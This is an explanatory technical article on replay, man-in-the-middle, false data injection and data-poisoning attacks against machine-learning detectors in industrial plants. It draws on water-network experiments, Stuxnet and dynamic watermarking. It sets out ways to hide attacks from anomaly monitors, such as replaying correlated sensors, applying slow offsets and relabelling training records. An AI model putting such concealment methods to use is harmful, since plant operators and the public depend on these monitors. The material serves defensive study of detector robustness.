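# Attacks on the data channel of machine learning systems: replay, man-in-the-middle, false data injection and unauthorised data updates

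## How data reaches a learning system in a physical plant, and four ways to corrupt it

A cyber-physical system, such as a water works, power grid, factory line or modern car, uses networked computers, sensors and actuators to run a physical process. Engineers increasingly add machine learning models to these systems to forecast demand, warn of failing equipment, flag intrusions or choose the next control action. The models receive information about the process only through a data channel, which consists of every link and store that data passes through between the sensor and the model, in training or in operation. An attacker who controls part of that channel can mislead the model without touching its code or parameters.

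Research deals mostly with four attacks: replay, man-in-the-middle, false data injection and unauthorised updates of stored data. The example of a water tank shows how they differ. The water level is normally 2.0 m, and the tank overflows at 3.0 m. A pump fills the tank while consumers draw from it, and the level rises by about 0.5 m an hour when the pump is running. Starting from the normal level, the tank would therefore overflow after about two hours of unwanted pumping.

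### From the sensor to the model and back

The shortest path a reading can take is around a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop in three steps. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller calculates a response from that value and a target, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, acts on the process. At the tank, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the same program repeatedly. The sensor reports 1.9 m, the set point is 2.0 m, and the PLC switches the pump on, with no machine learning involved at this stage.

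A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system then collects values from many PLCs, often over radio, telephone lines or satellite, and displays them in a control room where operators can change the set points. It also passes the values to a data historian, a database that keeps the plant's past measurements.

A model can sit at almost any of these points. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples for each layer. Some PLCs now run small pre-trained models that look for anomalies. Other models read SCADA data to give early warning of equipment trouble, or use the historian's records to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models tend to sit in the business network and may work on data exported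 from the plant.

The model's location determines how many places an attacker can corrupt its data. A model inside the PLC depends only on the sensor and a short wire. A model that reads the historian depends on the sensor, the PLC, the long-distance link, the SCADA server and the database, and a false value that enters at any of them reaches it. If the attacker alters readings between the PLC and the control room, the model and the operator see false readings, but the PLC still has the true tank level and controls the pump properly. If the attacker alters them between the sensor and the PLC, the PLC receives false readings too and controls the pump incorrectly.

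The model's output travels back along the same route. Suppose a model in the control room forecasts heavy morning demand and raises the set point to 2.2 m. The SCADA system sends the new set point to the PLC, the PLC compares it with the latest reading, and the pump starts. In many plants the model only recommends a change, and a person decides whether to make it. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation. But a human check probably helps less against corrupted data than against a faulty model, because the operator's screen usually relies on the same readings.

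Much of this route is poorly defended. Many plant protocols have no authentication at any level, NIST warns, which leaves an attacker free to replay, modify or spoof data, and most have no built-in integrity checks either. (Some vehicle and industrial protocols do carry authentication tags.)

### From the store into training

The historian also supplies the training data. An engineer exports, say, a year of records, cleans them, labels them (for example as "normal" or "leak"), fits a model to them, tests it and installs it. When the plant changes, for example because someone replaces the pump or a new housing estate joins the network, the engineer has to update the model.

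Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed 65 papers on detectors that adapt to new data. They distinguish retraining, which discards the old model and fits a new one to the old and new data together, from incremental learning, which adjusts the existing model using the most recent data. A common variant trains repeatedly on a sliding window, a fixed number of the most recent readings.

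This choice affects how much of the training set an attacker can falsify and how long the false readings stay in it. With a 30-day window, an attacker who falsifies the level readings for 30 days replaces the entire training set. In a store that goes back five years, the same 30 days make up less than 2 per cent. However, the window drops all the false readings within 30 days of the attack ending, while the growing store keeps them until somebody finds them.

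The training set may also come from a database that is itself a copy. Links between databases can automatically copy a historian's contents elsewhere, and NIST lists badly configured links as a vulnerability because they may let outsiders read or manipulate the data. CISA tells owners to find out where their training data is stored and who can view or modify it, and to ask the same about vendors who work remotely or from a cloud service. These checks matter because, as *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, explains, a model gets its decision logic from data, so anyone who controls the data also controls how the model decides.

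### Four attacks on one tank

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker gets between two parties and can read, block or alter their messages. The term refers to the attacker's position, while replay and false data injection refer to what the attacker sends, either from that position or from a captured sensor. In a replay attack, the attacker resends genuine old data as if it were current. In false data injection, which some papers call false data insertion, the attacker supplies invented or altered measurements. In an unauthorised data update, the attacker adds, changes or deletes stored data or labels without permission. If the corrupted data then distorts what a model learns, the result is poisoning. Readings falsified in transit can also poison a model once the historian has recorded them.

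Published taxonomies divide these attacks differently, and they disagree with each other. Moriano and colleagues list false data injection, masquerade, spoofing, replay and man-in-the-middle as five kinds of integrity attack. Their spoofing (injecting malicious messages into the network) is hard to tell from their false data injection, and a man-in-the-middle could carry out most of the rest. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, has separate headings for replay, message insertion, message deletion, message modification and man-in-the-middle. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists man-in-the-middle, data poisoning and evasion (input crafted to make a model err) as separate attack vectors. So when two papers report results against "man-in-the-middle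 attacks", it is worth checking what the attacker did with the messages in each. The differences between the attacks are easy to see at the tank.

In a replay, the attacker records the tank's level readings one day, when they hover around 2.0 m, and sends them the next day in place of the live ones. The replayed readings are genuine and include the sensor's own noise (1.99, 2.01, 2.00), but the tank can fill to 3.0 m without the readings showing it. The replay does not itself move any water, and Moriano and colleagues describe it as a distraction that hides another attack. It does damage of its own only if the old readings reach the controller. The PLC then switches the pump to suit the previous day's consumption, and if people use less water than they did that day, the level gradually rises uncorrected.

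A man-in-the-middle between the control room and the PLC can rewrite traffic in both directions. Suppose the model controls the pump directly, receives a reading of 2.0 m and sends "pump off". The attacker changes the command to "pump on" and reports a falling level, as if the pump were off and consumers were draining the tank. When the model responds with "pump on", the attacker lets the reported level climb back towards 2.0 m. The real pump runs throughout, and two hours later the tank overflows, while the control room's records show sensible commands followed by the expected readings. The attacker needs some knowledge of the plant to keep the readings consistent with the commands. If the model runs the pump for ten minutes, for example, the reported level has to rise by about 8 cm. A float switch wired straight to the pump would defeat the attack, since neither message passes through it.

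With false data injection, the attacker subtracts 0.5 m from each reading on its way to the controller. The controller brings the *reported* level to 2.0 m, so the true level settles at 2.5 m and the tank loses half its safety margin. A surge of more than 0.5 m, which the tank would normally absorb, now makes it overflow. The offset alone would cause an overflow only if the attacker subtracted a full metre. The attacker can also introduce the offset gradually. Moriano and colleagues describe injection attacks on networked household and industrial devices that begin within the small error a system tolerates and then grow.

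In an unauthorised data update, the attacker edits last year's records so that levels up to 3.0 m carry the label "normal". The edit has no effect until the detector is next retrained, after which it accepts levels from 1.8 to 3.0 m instead of 1.8 to 2.2 m. If the tank then fills to 2.9 m, the true reading reaches the model intact but raises no alarm, possibly months after the attacker has left.

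### Integrity, authenticity and freshness

A receiver can try to catch false readings by checking three properties of each message. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, authenticity means that it came from the claimed sender, and freshness means that the message is current.

A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. Computing it requires no secret, so an attacker on the network who changes "2.0 m" to "1.5 m" can compute the hash of the new text and send the two together. A hash therefore helps only if the receiver gets it by a route the attacker does not control. A message authentication code is a short tag computed with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for a changed message. A digital signature likewise reveals changes, but the sender makes it with a private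 key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature also shows who made it, whereas either holder of a shared key could have made a message authentication code.

People often use the single term "integrity check" for all of these. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, advises writers of internet standards not to use it for a cryptographic hash or a protected checksum, partly because the real aim may be to establish where the data came from, and partly because some checksums have no cryptographic protection.

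None of these tags provides freshness. Suppose that on Monday the sensor sends this message, with a valid authentication code attached:

> Tank 4, level 2.0 m

The attacker cannot alter the message but can replay it. On Tuesday, with the water at 2.9 m, the attacker blocks the live message and sends a copy of Monday's. The PLC recomputes the code from the same text and key, gets the same answer, and accepts the message. The message has integrity, because nobody altered the text, and authenticity, because the sensor wrote it, but the reading is a day old.

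The remedy is to put something in the message that cannot repeat:

> Tank 4, level 2.0 m, message 1041

If the last message the PLC accepted was number 2480, it rejects this one. The number has to be part of the text that the code covers, or the attacker will replace it with a new one. A timestamp also works, but it requires synchronised clocks and some tolerance for delay, and a message replayed within that tolerance will be accepted. Alternatively, the PLC can send the sensor a random number, used only once, and reject any reply that doesn't contain it. This needs no clock but adds an extra message for every reading.

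These protections cover data only in transit. An attacker who captures a sensor can use its key to put a valid tag and a fresh counter on a false reading. Checking data on arrival doesn't protect it once it is stored in the historian. For stored data, NSA recommends hashes to detect changes, a digital signature on the original dataset and on each revision by the person who made it, and an append-only record of changes. It also recommends that engineers check the database's certificate at every training run, and abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. These measures have to be in place before an attacker gets in, because signing a dataset that has already been altered certifies the alteration.

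### Residuals, recall and detectors that reconstruct

When messages carry no tags, or when the attacker holds the key, what remains is to ask whether the readings make physical sense. The usual quantity is the residual, the difference between a received measurement and the value a model predicts:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

Suppose the last reading was 1.95 m and the pump has run for six minutes since, which should add 0.05 m. The model predicts 2.00 m and the sensor reports 2.01 m. The residual is 0.01 m, below the alarm threshold of 0.10 m, so the alarm does not go off. If the attacker subtracts 0.5 m from the sensor's reading, the PLC receives 1.51 m, the residual is −0.49 m, and the alarm goes off. Moriano and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies false data injection by comparing residuals with a predefined threshold.

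It has a weakness that appears at the next reading, six minutes later. The true level is then 2.06 m and the reported level is 1.56 m. The model started from the last *received* value, 1.51 m, and added 0.05 m, so it also predicts 1.56 m and the residual is zero. A predictor this simple can detect a constant offset only when the offset begins. If the attacker adds the offset one centimetre per reading, the residual never exceeds the sensor's ordinary noise, and the offset reaches the full half metre after 50 readings, or five hours.

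Slow changes also cause trouble in training. Plants drift for innocent reasons, and NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be poisoning. This seems a reasonable first guess, but an attacker who knows the rule can alter the data gradually, and a model that retrains to follow drift will then learn the attacker's changes.

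A detector's recall is the share of attacked time steps or cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal ones that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 time steps are under attack and a detector flags 80 of those 100, its recall is 80 per cent. If it also flags 9 of the 900 normal steps, its false alarm rate is 1 per cent. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags everything has perfect recall but also a false alarm rate of 100 per cent. Lowering the residual threshold from 0.10 m to 0.05 m catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms from noise.

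At one reading a minute, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 14 false alarms a day for a single tank. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. Recall also depends on what is counted. A detector that flags one minute of a two-hour attack has a recall below 1 per cent if one counts time steps and 100 per cent if one counts attacks. Counting attacks is arguably more useful for an operator who needs one timely warning, provided the flagged minute comes before the overflow.

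Many learned detectors reconstruct the current readings instead of predicting the next ones. They typically use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. Engineers train it only on normal records. The compressed form is too small for an exact copy, so the reconstruction depends on regularities in those records, such as a level rising when a pump runs. The detector raises an alarm when the difference between the readings and their reconstruction, another kind of residual, exceeds a threshold.

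Suppose the network receives four readings from the tank, namely the pump's state, the inflow, the outflow and the change in level over the past hour. In the training data, the level rises by 0.5 m when the pump is running, 15 cubic metres flow in and 10 flow out. If an attacker freezes only the level reading, the network receives the same pump state and flows with a rise of zero. It might reconstruct that zero as 0.4 m, and the large error reveals the attack. If the attacker instead replays all four readings from the same hour yesterday, the combination is genuine, so the network reconstructs it well and the error stays small.

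This design is useful because it needs no examples of attacks. Moriano and colleagues point out that data with anomaly labels is scarce, which makes methods that learn from normal data alone easier to apply. These methods do need training data that is free of attacks, because if an attacker slips manipulated records into the training set, the network learns to reconstruct the attack.

### How this differs from a sticker on a road sign

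Better-known attacks on machine learning alter the object a sensor is observing. Gupta and Passerone collect many examples from vehicle vision. In one experiment, a classifier read a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 80 after researchers aimed a patch of sunlight at it with a round mirror. In another, a printed patch on a car's bonnet kept an object detector from finding the car. Retroreflective patches on signs cause misreadings only at night, when headlights strike them.

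In all of these cases the data channel works correctly, and the fault lies in how the model interprets the image. The camera records what is in front of it, and the image arrives unaltered, on time and, if the system uses tags, with a valid tag. In the tank example the channel delivers false data. A report of 2.0 m from a tank that stands at 2.9 m would mislead a human operator as well as a flawless model. Making the model more robust to odd-looking input does not help against a replay, because replayed input looks normal.

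The two kinds of attack can overlap. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) surveys evasion attacks, in which small changes to a model's input during operation cause a wrong output. In one of its examples, an attacker slightly perturbs the readings of flow into or out of a tank of sulphuric acid, the anomaly detector misses the problem, and the acid overflows. If the perturbed readings arrive over the network, this is false data injection with values chosen to exploit one model's weaknesses. An authentication code on the flow readings would stop it unless the attacker had captured the sensor, but would not have stopped the attack with the mirror.

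## Replayed readings against water-system attack detectors

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of a replay in a real plant. It attacked the industrial controllers at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), its purpose was to make the controllers work as the attackers intended and to hide the changes from the operators.

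Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the more complex of Stuxnet's two attack routines. Natanz ran thousands of unreliable centrifuges, so a protection system isolated any that vibrated by closing the valves around them, and it vented gas when the pressure in a group rose too far. One controller did this for up to 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet took over that controller and cut its ordinary program off from the real sensors and valves. In Langner's account, as Threatpost reported it, the malware recorded 21 seconds of healthy sensor readings and looped them on the monitoring screens while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The ordinary program kept running on the same false values, and alarm software that relied on them was not triggered. Because the false readings came from inside the controller, an authentication code on its messages to the control room would have verified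 those readings as genuine.

A 21-second loop repeats every small fluctuation almost three times a minute, so a program that looked for repeats would probably have caught it. An attacker can avoid this by recording whole days of readings. Water networks suit this approach because people use water on a daily rhythm, so the readings from ten o'clock yesterday look plausible at ten o'clock today.

### Two water networks and one detector

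In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues used data from two water networks to test whether a learned detector would notice such a replay.

The BATADAL dataset comes from a simulated water network and is named after a competition, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms. It contains a year of normal operation and 14 attacks, with values from 43 sensors every 15 minutes. Seven sensors record tank levels, 12 record pressures, and 24 record flows and the on/off states of pumps and a valve. The competition data already contained some concealment added by hand, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without it.

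WADI is a small physical network at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with two elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and three PLCs. It supplied 14 days of normal data and two days that contain 15 attacks. The experiments used 82 of its 103 sensors, with a reading every second.

The detector was an autoencoder that Taormina and Galelli had published in 2018. At each time step it takes the $n$ sensor readings $x_i$, produces reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$, and averages the squared differences:

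$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The alarm threshold is a value that this error exceeded in only 0.5 per cent of the training data. To cut false alarms, the detector averages the error over the last 45 minutes on BATADAL, or the last 60 seconds on WADI, before comparing it with the threshold.

Even with no attempt at concealment, the detector missed 40 per cent of the attacked time steps on BATADAL (recall 0.60) and 32 per cent on WADI (recall 0.68). The false alarm rate was about 1 per cent on both, which is roughly one false alarm a day on BATADAL, which has 96 time steps a day, and about 14 minutes of false alarm a day on WADI.

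### Replaying every sensor

The attacker in these experiments manipulates the physical process and also sits between the PLCs and the SCADA system, where the detector gets its data. During the manipulation, the attacker replaces the current readings sent to the detector with readings from the same hour on an earlier day. For a 50-hour manipulation, for example, Erba and colleagues replayed readings from 72 hours earlier, so that the recording contained only normal operation.

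When the attacker replayed all the sensors, recall fell from 0.60 to 0 on BATADAL and from 0.68 to 0.07 on WADI. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector and did no computation. Recall also fell to 0, from 0.63 and 0.67, for two other kinds of neural network that Erba and colleagues trained on BATADAL.

The detectors received normal data and correctly classified it as normal. On WADI, the remaining 7 per cent is still above the 1 per cent false alarm rate, so the replay did not hide the attack completely, but an operator would have had very little evidence of it.

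### Replaying only some of them

An attacker who has broken into one pumping station usually can't replay readings from the whole network, because the other stations may be kilometres away on different links. Suppose the station feeds a tank across town. At seven on Sunday morning, the pump was off and the tank level was steady. At seven on Monday, the pump is running and the tank is filling. If the attacker replays only the station's Sunday readings, the detector receives data showing the pump off, no flow, and the tank filling. This contradiction raises the reconstruction error, as the frozen level reading did in the earlier tank example.

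In *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Erba (2023) compares the situation to two security cameras filming the same public place. If one shows old footage, anyone who looks at both screens can see that the scenes differ.

So a partial replay can make an attack *more* visible than no concealment at all. A crude way to see how much is to count the pairs of sensors in which one reading is old and the other is live. With $k$ of $n$ sensors replayed there are $k(n-k)$ such pairs. For BATADAL's 43 sensors that gives 82 mixed pairs when the attacker replays two sensors, 460 with 20, 120 with 40, and none with all 43. The count treats every pair as equally informative, which is false, but the recall that Erba and colleagues measured has much the same hump:

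| Sensors replayed | Recall on BATADAL (43 sensors) | Recall on WADI (82 sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 60 | – | 0.70 |
| 70 | – | 0.55 |
| 80 | – | 0.15 |
| All | 0 | 0.07 |

The paper's main conclusion is that replay conceals an attack only if the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the sensors. This is roughly right for BATADAL. Replaying readings from 2 to 35 sensors always raised recall above 0.60, and replay began to conceal attacks somewhere between 35 sensors (81 per cent) and 40 (93 per cent).

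The 95 per cent rule is wrong for WADI, where replaying three sensors, under 4 per cent of the total, cut recall from 0.68 to 0.40. Recall was below 0.68 for 2 to 10 sensors, above it for 15 to 60, and below it again from 70 upwards. Replay therefore helps the attacker in two ranges, and the rule omits the lower one, which is easier to reach. The paper's remark that replay lowers recall on WADI, "especially when the attacker manipulates 3 or more features", is also wrong, because replaying 15 to 60 sensors raised it.

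The small sets probably work because Erba and colleagues picked, for each attack, the sensors that a separate attack, computed with full knowledge of the detector, had altered most often. These tend to be the sensors in which the manipulation shows. Replaying them removes most of the evidence, and three old readings among 82 create few contradictions. An attacker without that knowledge would probably choose less effective sensors. It is less clear why the same method fails on BATADAL, but its pumps, pressures and levels may depend more closely on each other.

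In a more realistic test, the attacker replayed readings from all the sensors attached to one PLC. On BATADAL, this cut recall to 0.36, much lower than any of the hand-picked sets of up to 35 sensors did. Sensors on one PLC probably measure the same pumps and tanks, so replaying them together keeps their readings consistent with each other, and the replay can be detected only through their weaker relationships with the rest of the network. On WADI, recall was 0.64, which the paper describes as an increase although it is slightly below the original 0.68.

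Which sensors the attacker controls therefore matters at least as much as how many. A defender would be wrong to treat the 95 per cent figure as a safety margin.

### Computed alterations

Erba and colleagues also tested attackers who calculate false readings instead of copying old ones. One has full knowledge of the detector and adjusts readings within their normal ranges to reduce the error. The other knows nothing about the detector's internals and uses a neural network, trained on recorded normal data, to make abnormal readings look normal.

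When the attacker controlled every sensor, simple replay worked at least as well as both computed attacks. On BATADAL, replay reduced the detector's recall to 0, while both computed attacks left it at 0.14. On WADI, replay and the fully informed attacker both reduced recall to 0.07, while the uninformed attacker reduced it only to 0.31.

When the attacker controlled few sensors, the computed attacks evaded detection far better than replay. With ten BATADAL sensors, recall under the computed attacks was 0.22 with full knowledge and 0.35 without it, while replay raised it to 0.78. With four WADI sensors, the fully informed attack cut recall to 0.12, against 0.44 for replay. Computed readings can be adjusted to match the untouched sensors' current readings, whereas a recording matches them only by chance. For the single BATADAL PLC, though, replay was nearly as effective as the computed attack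 (recall of 0.36 against 0.34) and required much less of the attacker.

The computed attacks also worked on running equipment. Erba and colleagues installed the detector at WADI with 62 sensors, trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, and carried out five physical manipulations. The detector caught four when nothing was concealed and none when the readings were altered as they arrived. In a seven-hour run with no attack, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, nearly 5 per cent of the time, so the 1 per cent false-alarm rate from the recorded data was somewhat too low.

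### Correlation between sensors as a defence

The table of replay results also shows how much a defender gains by keeping some sensors out of the attacker's reach. On BATADAL, three such sensors raise recall from 0 to 0.25, and 13 raise it to 0.83, which is higher than with no replay at all. On WADI, the defender needs more of them, as 12 bring recall to 0.55 and 22 bring it to 0.70.

These were also the sensors that the fully informed attack had needed least, so a defender who chose sensors deliberately might need fewer. The result for one PLC suggests that a second level gauge on the same tank, on a separate link, is probably more useful than another sensor at the far end of the network. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor's signal would eventually prevent the attack at the process level, but would hinder normal operation.

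Correlations between sensors help only if the detector checks them, and Erba found that detectors differ a good deal in this. The thesis reports tests, first published in 2022, of six detectors on BATADAL against three simple kinds of false data, the first of which was partial replay. Three detectors based on autoencoders, a type of neural network, coped with it. Another detector used rules about which conditions occur together, and replaying readings from 4 of the 43 sensors brought its recall close to zero. The remaining two examined one sensor at a time, so they had no correlations to check.

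In the next test, Erba replayed the readings from all the sensors but shuffled the time steps. A tank might then appear almost full at 10:00, almost empty at 10:15 and full again at 10:30, which no pump could achieve. The basic autoencoder's recall still fell from 0.63 to 0, because it processes one time step at a time and each time step in the shuffled recording is genuine. Of the three neural networks, only the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences, kept a useful part of its recall, which fell from 0.63 to 0.37.

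The crudest test froze every sensor at its last value before the attack. An attacker could cause this just by blocking new messages, since many industrial devices keep using the last value they received. The recall of all three neural networks fell to 0.003 or less. A person would surely have become suspicious when 43 values stayed the same for hours, but the networks had learned little about how much readings should vary, and the frozen combination of values was a normal one.

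Erba then built a combined detector to fill these gaps. One part predicts the tank levels at the next time step from the other readings, and the other raises an alarm if a sensor varies less than it should. The combined detector had a recall of 0.61 on the unconcealed attacks, 1.00 on the shuffled and frozen data, and 0.96 on the readings altered by a neural network. Its false alarm rate was between 1 and 3 per cent. Against partial replay it did about as well as the autoencoders, although its recall dropped sooner once the attacker controlled 30 or more sensors.

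This approach still can't detect a full replay in the original order. As Erba points out, such a replay preserves the relations between sensors, the order of events and the statistics of each signal. The readings may jump when the recording replaces the live data, and a detector that tracks changes over time could catch that, but an attacker can look for a moment when the two nearly match. After that, the readings contain no evidence of the replay. The defender has to add something that an old recording can't contain, such as a counter or random number in each message, or a physical watermark, which is a secret random signal in the control commands that must show up in genuine measurements.

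### A newer detector with the same weakness

Newer models still have this problem. *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for radio jamming in factories, where wireless sensors report on the condition of machines. Like the water-system detectors, it judges whether incoming measurements look normal, but its figures can't be compared directly with those for BATADAL and WADI because it doesn't monitor water or any other physical process.

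The system measures how the Wi-Fi signal arrives on each of 52 narrow frequency bands, which a jammer can hardly avoid disturbing. A tiny neural network on each sensor node screens these measurements about eight seconds at a time and passes suspicious stretches to a larger computer. A second stage there classifies them and computes three anomaly scores, one of which depends on how well a generative model can reconstruct the data.

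In ordinary tests the system detected all the known types of jamming and 97.1 per cent of windows from types it had never encountered, with a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. Bouferroum and colleagues also tested deliberate evasion over the radio link, using full knowledge of the models to compute small disturbances, and fewer than 2 per cent of these attacks evaded detection.

Bouferroum and colleagues then considered a man-in-the-middle at the gateway between the two stages, who can change the data after the sensor node has flagged it. Random alterations evaded the second stage at most 13.5 per cent of the time, replayed measurements evaded it 93.7 per cent of the time, and combined attacks always did. They take the low figure for random alterations as evidence that the second stage resists manipulation other than replay. That seems generous, because random alterations are about the weakest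 attack possible, and the WADI results show that computed alterations can be much more effective.

A replay at this gateway leaves one clue. The sensor node has already flagged the data as suspicious, and it flags only 8.6 per cent of harmless windows, so a long run of flagged windows that all turn out to look clean would be odd. People moving about the room can also cause such runs, so this would be more a reason to investigate than proof of an attack.

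Bouferroum and colleagues propose to deal with the gateway attacker outside the learned model, and they list three measures without reporting tests of any of them:

- **Nonces.** A nonce is a number used only once. The sensor node attaches one to each window of measurements, and the second stage rejects windows that arrive again or out of order.
- **Mutual authentication.** The sensor node and the receiving computer each prove their identity through TLS 1.3, a standard protocol for secure connections, so that an attacker cannot substitute a false gateway.
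- **A heartbeat.** The two ends exchange a regular signal, every five seconds by default, and treat an interruption as a possible sign of interception.

The nonce is meant to prevent replay, and an authentication tag must cover it. The secure connection must run from the sensor node to the second stage. If it ends at the gateway, an attacker who has taken over the genuine gateway can change the data there without impersonating anything. The heartbeat check is weaker because an attacker who lets the heartbeat through on time will not trigger it.

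With the tags and nonces in place, the replay that worked 93.7 per cent of the time should fail before the model receives the data. The same measures would stop the replays on BATADAL and WADI if the attacker controlled only the network between the PLCs and the control room, but not if the attacker were inside the sensor node or, like Stuxnet, inside the PLC.

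## Replayed camera images against a robot, and the watermark test

A physical watermark can expose a replay even when the attacker has captured a sensor and can put valid tags and counters on old readings, because it tests how the physical process responds instead of whether the message is authentic. The controller keeps adding new random disturbances to its commands, so replayed readings show the response to earlier disturbances instead of the current ones.

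Control engineers have studied the watermark test since 2009, mostly on systems with a few measurements and known equations. In 2026, researchers applied it to a simulated robot arm that uses camera images to steer beside a moving human arm.

### Why the residuals return to normal

The learned detectors on the water networks had no exact model of the plant. A detector that has one, and that also receives every command, ought to do better, because it can check whether the readings follow from the commands. Mo and Sinopoli showed in 2009 that in many plants it soon does no better. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out the result for a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes:

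$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+v_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$ (such as tank levels, or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints), $u_k$ is the command, and $y_k$ is the vector of sensor readings. The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over to the next step, $B$ describes how the command changes the state, and $C$ describes how the sensors measure the state. The terms $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random noise.

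The controller has only the readings, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines predictions with noisy measurements. At each step the filter starts from a prediction $\hat{x}^-_k$, computes the residual $y_k-C\hat{x}^-_k$, and corrects the prediction by $K$ times the residual. The gain $K$ sets how far a reading moves the estimate. The controller multiplies the corrected estimate by a second gain, $L$, to get the command, and the filter then predicts the next state. Put together, these steps give

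$$\hat{x}^-_{k+1}=(A+BL)(I-KC)\,\hat{x}^-_k+(A+BL)K\,y_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The true state does not appear in this equation. Each prediction depends only on the previous prediction and the reading received, so old readings lead the filter back to its old predictions and the controller back to its old commands.

At first the new predictions differ from the old ones, because the filter begins the replay with an estimate of the plant's current state. The readings are the same both times and cancel out, so the difference $d_k$ follows

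$$d_{k+1}=(A+BL)(I-KC)\,d_k$$

The matrix $(A+BL)(I-KC)$ is stable if repeated multiplication by it shrinks every vector toward zero. In that case, $d_k$ shrinks toward zero and the residuals approach those of the original recording, which were normal. The detector then raises alarms only as often as it would with no attack.

Suppose a water tank's controller removes half of any estimated deviation at each step ($A+BL=0.5$) and its filter closes 60 per cent of the gap between prediction and reading ($I-KC=0.4$). The product of these two factors is 0.2, so during a replay the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size at each reading. If the predicted level is 0.30 m above the recording when the replay starts, the gap is 0.06 m at the next reading and 0.012 m at the one after. With an alarm threshold of 0.10 m, the detector raises a single alarm, or none if the levels match at the start.

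If the matrix is unstable, the difference grows until the detector catches the replay. But Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that if $K$ and $L$ are chosen to make this happen, an attacker could destabilise the whole system just by replaying old readings. For nonlinear plants, it is also hard to find gains that have this effect under replay and still keep normal operation stable.

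### A secret disturbance in the commands

The watermark changes the commands so that they no longer repeat. The simplest case is a process with no memory, whose output equals the command $u$ plus the watermark $\varphi$ plus noise $e$:

$$y=u+\varphi+e$$

Suppose the noise $e$ has variance 1 and the watermark $\varphi$ has variance 0.5. The detector receives both $u$ and $\varphi$, so it predicts $u+\varphi$. In normal operation the residual is $e$, with variance 1.

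During a replay, the reading is $u'+\varphi'+e'$, where the primes mark values from the time of the recording. The controller computes its command from replayed readings, so $u$ is about the same as $u'$, but it draws a fresh watermark. The residual is then

$$r=e'+\varphi'-\varphi$$

The three terms are independent, so their variances add, and the residual's variance is $1+0.5+0.5=2$. The old watermark contributes half of the increase from 1 to 2, so the variance would be only 1.5 if the attacker had made the recording before the engineers switched the watermark on.

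A single reading is weak evidence of which variance applies. If the detector raised an alarm whenever the residual exceeded 2 in either direction, it would flag 5 per cent of normal readings and 16 per cent of replayed ones. But over 100 readings, the average squared residual usually lies between 0.7 and 1.3 in normal operation and between 1.4 and 2.6 under replay, so the two are easy to tell apart.

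The detector can also use the watermark's actual values. Under replay the residual contains $-\varphi$, so it tends to be negative when the current watermark is positive, a tendency absent in normal operation. Salimi, Dey and Ahlén built a joint test of the residual and watermark that adds up evidence from successive readings. When false alarms are rare, the test's average detection delay has an upper bound inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example above, the divergence is 0.15 per reading for the residual alone and 0.30 for the residual and watermark together, so the joint test should need about half as many readings.

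Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call such methods active in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, because the defender acts on the plant instead of only analysing its data. Many papers call them dynamic watermarking. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) extended the tests to linear systems with several inputs and outputs whose sensors measure only part of the state, and proved that the tests detect a broader class of attacks than replay. Some recent papers use "dynamic" more narrowly, for a watermark whose strength changes during operation.

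### The price in control quality

The watermark disturbs the plant, and it has to be applied continuously because nobody knows when an attack will start. In the memoryless example, it raises the variance of the output in normal operation from 1 to 1.5. Such an increase could roughen the surfaces a machine tool produces or add to the wear on a pump.

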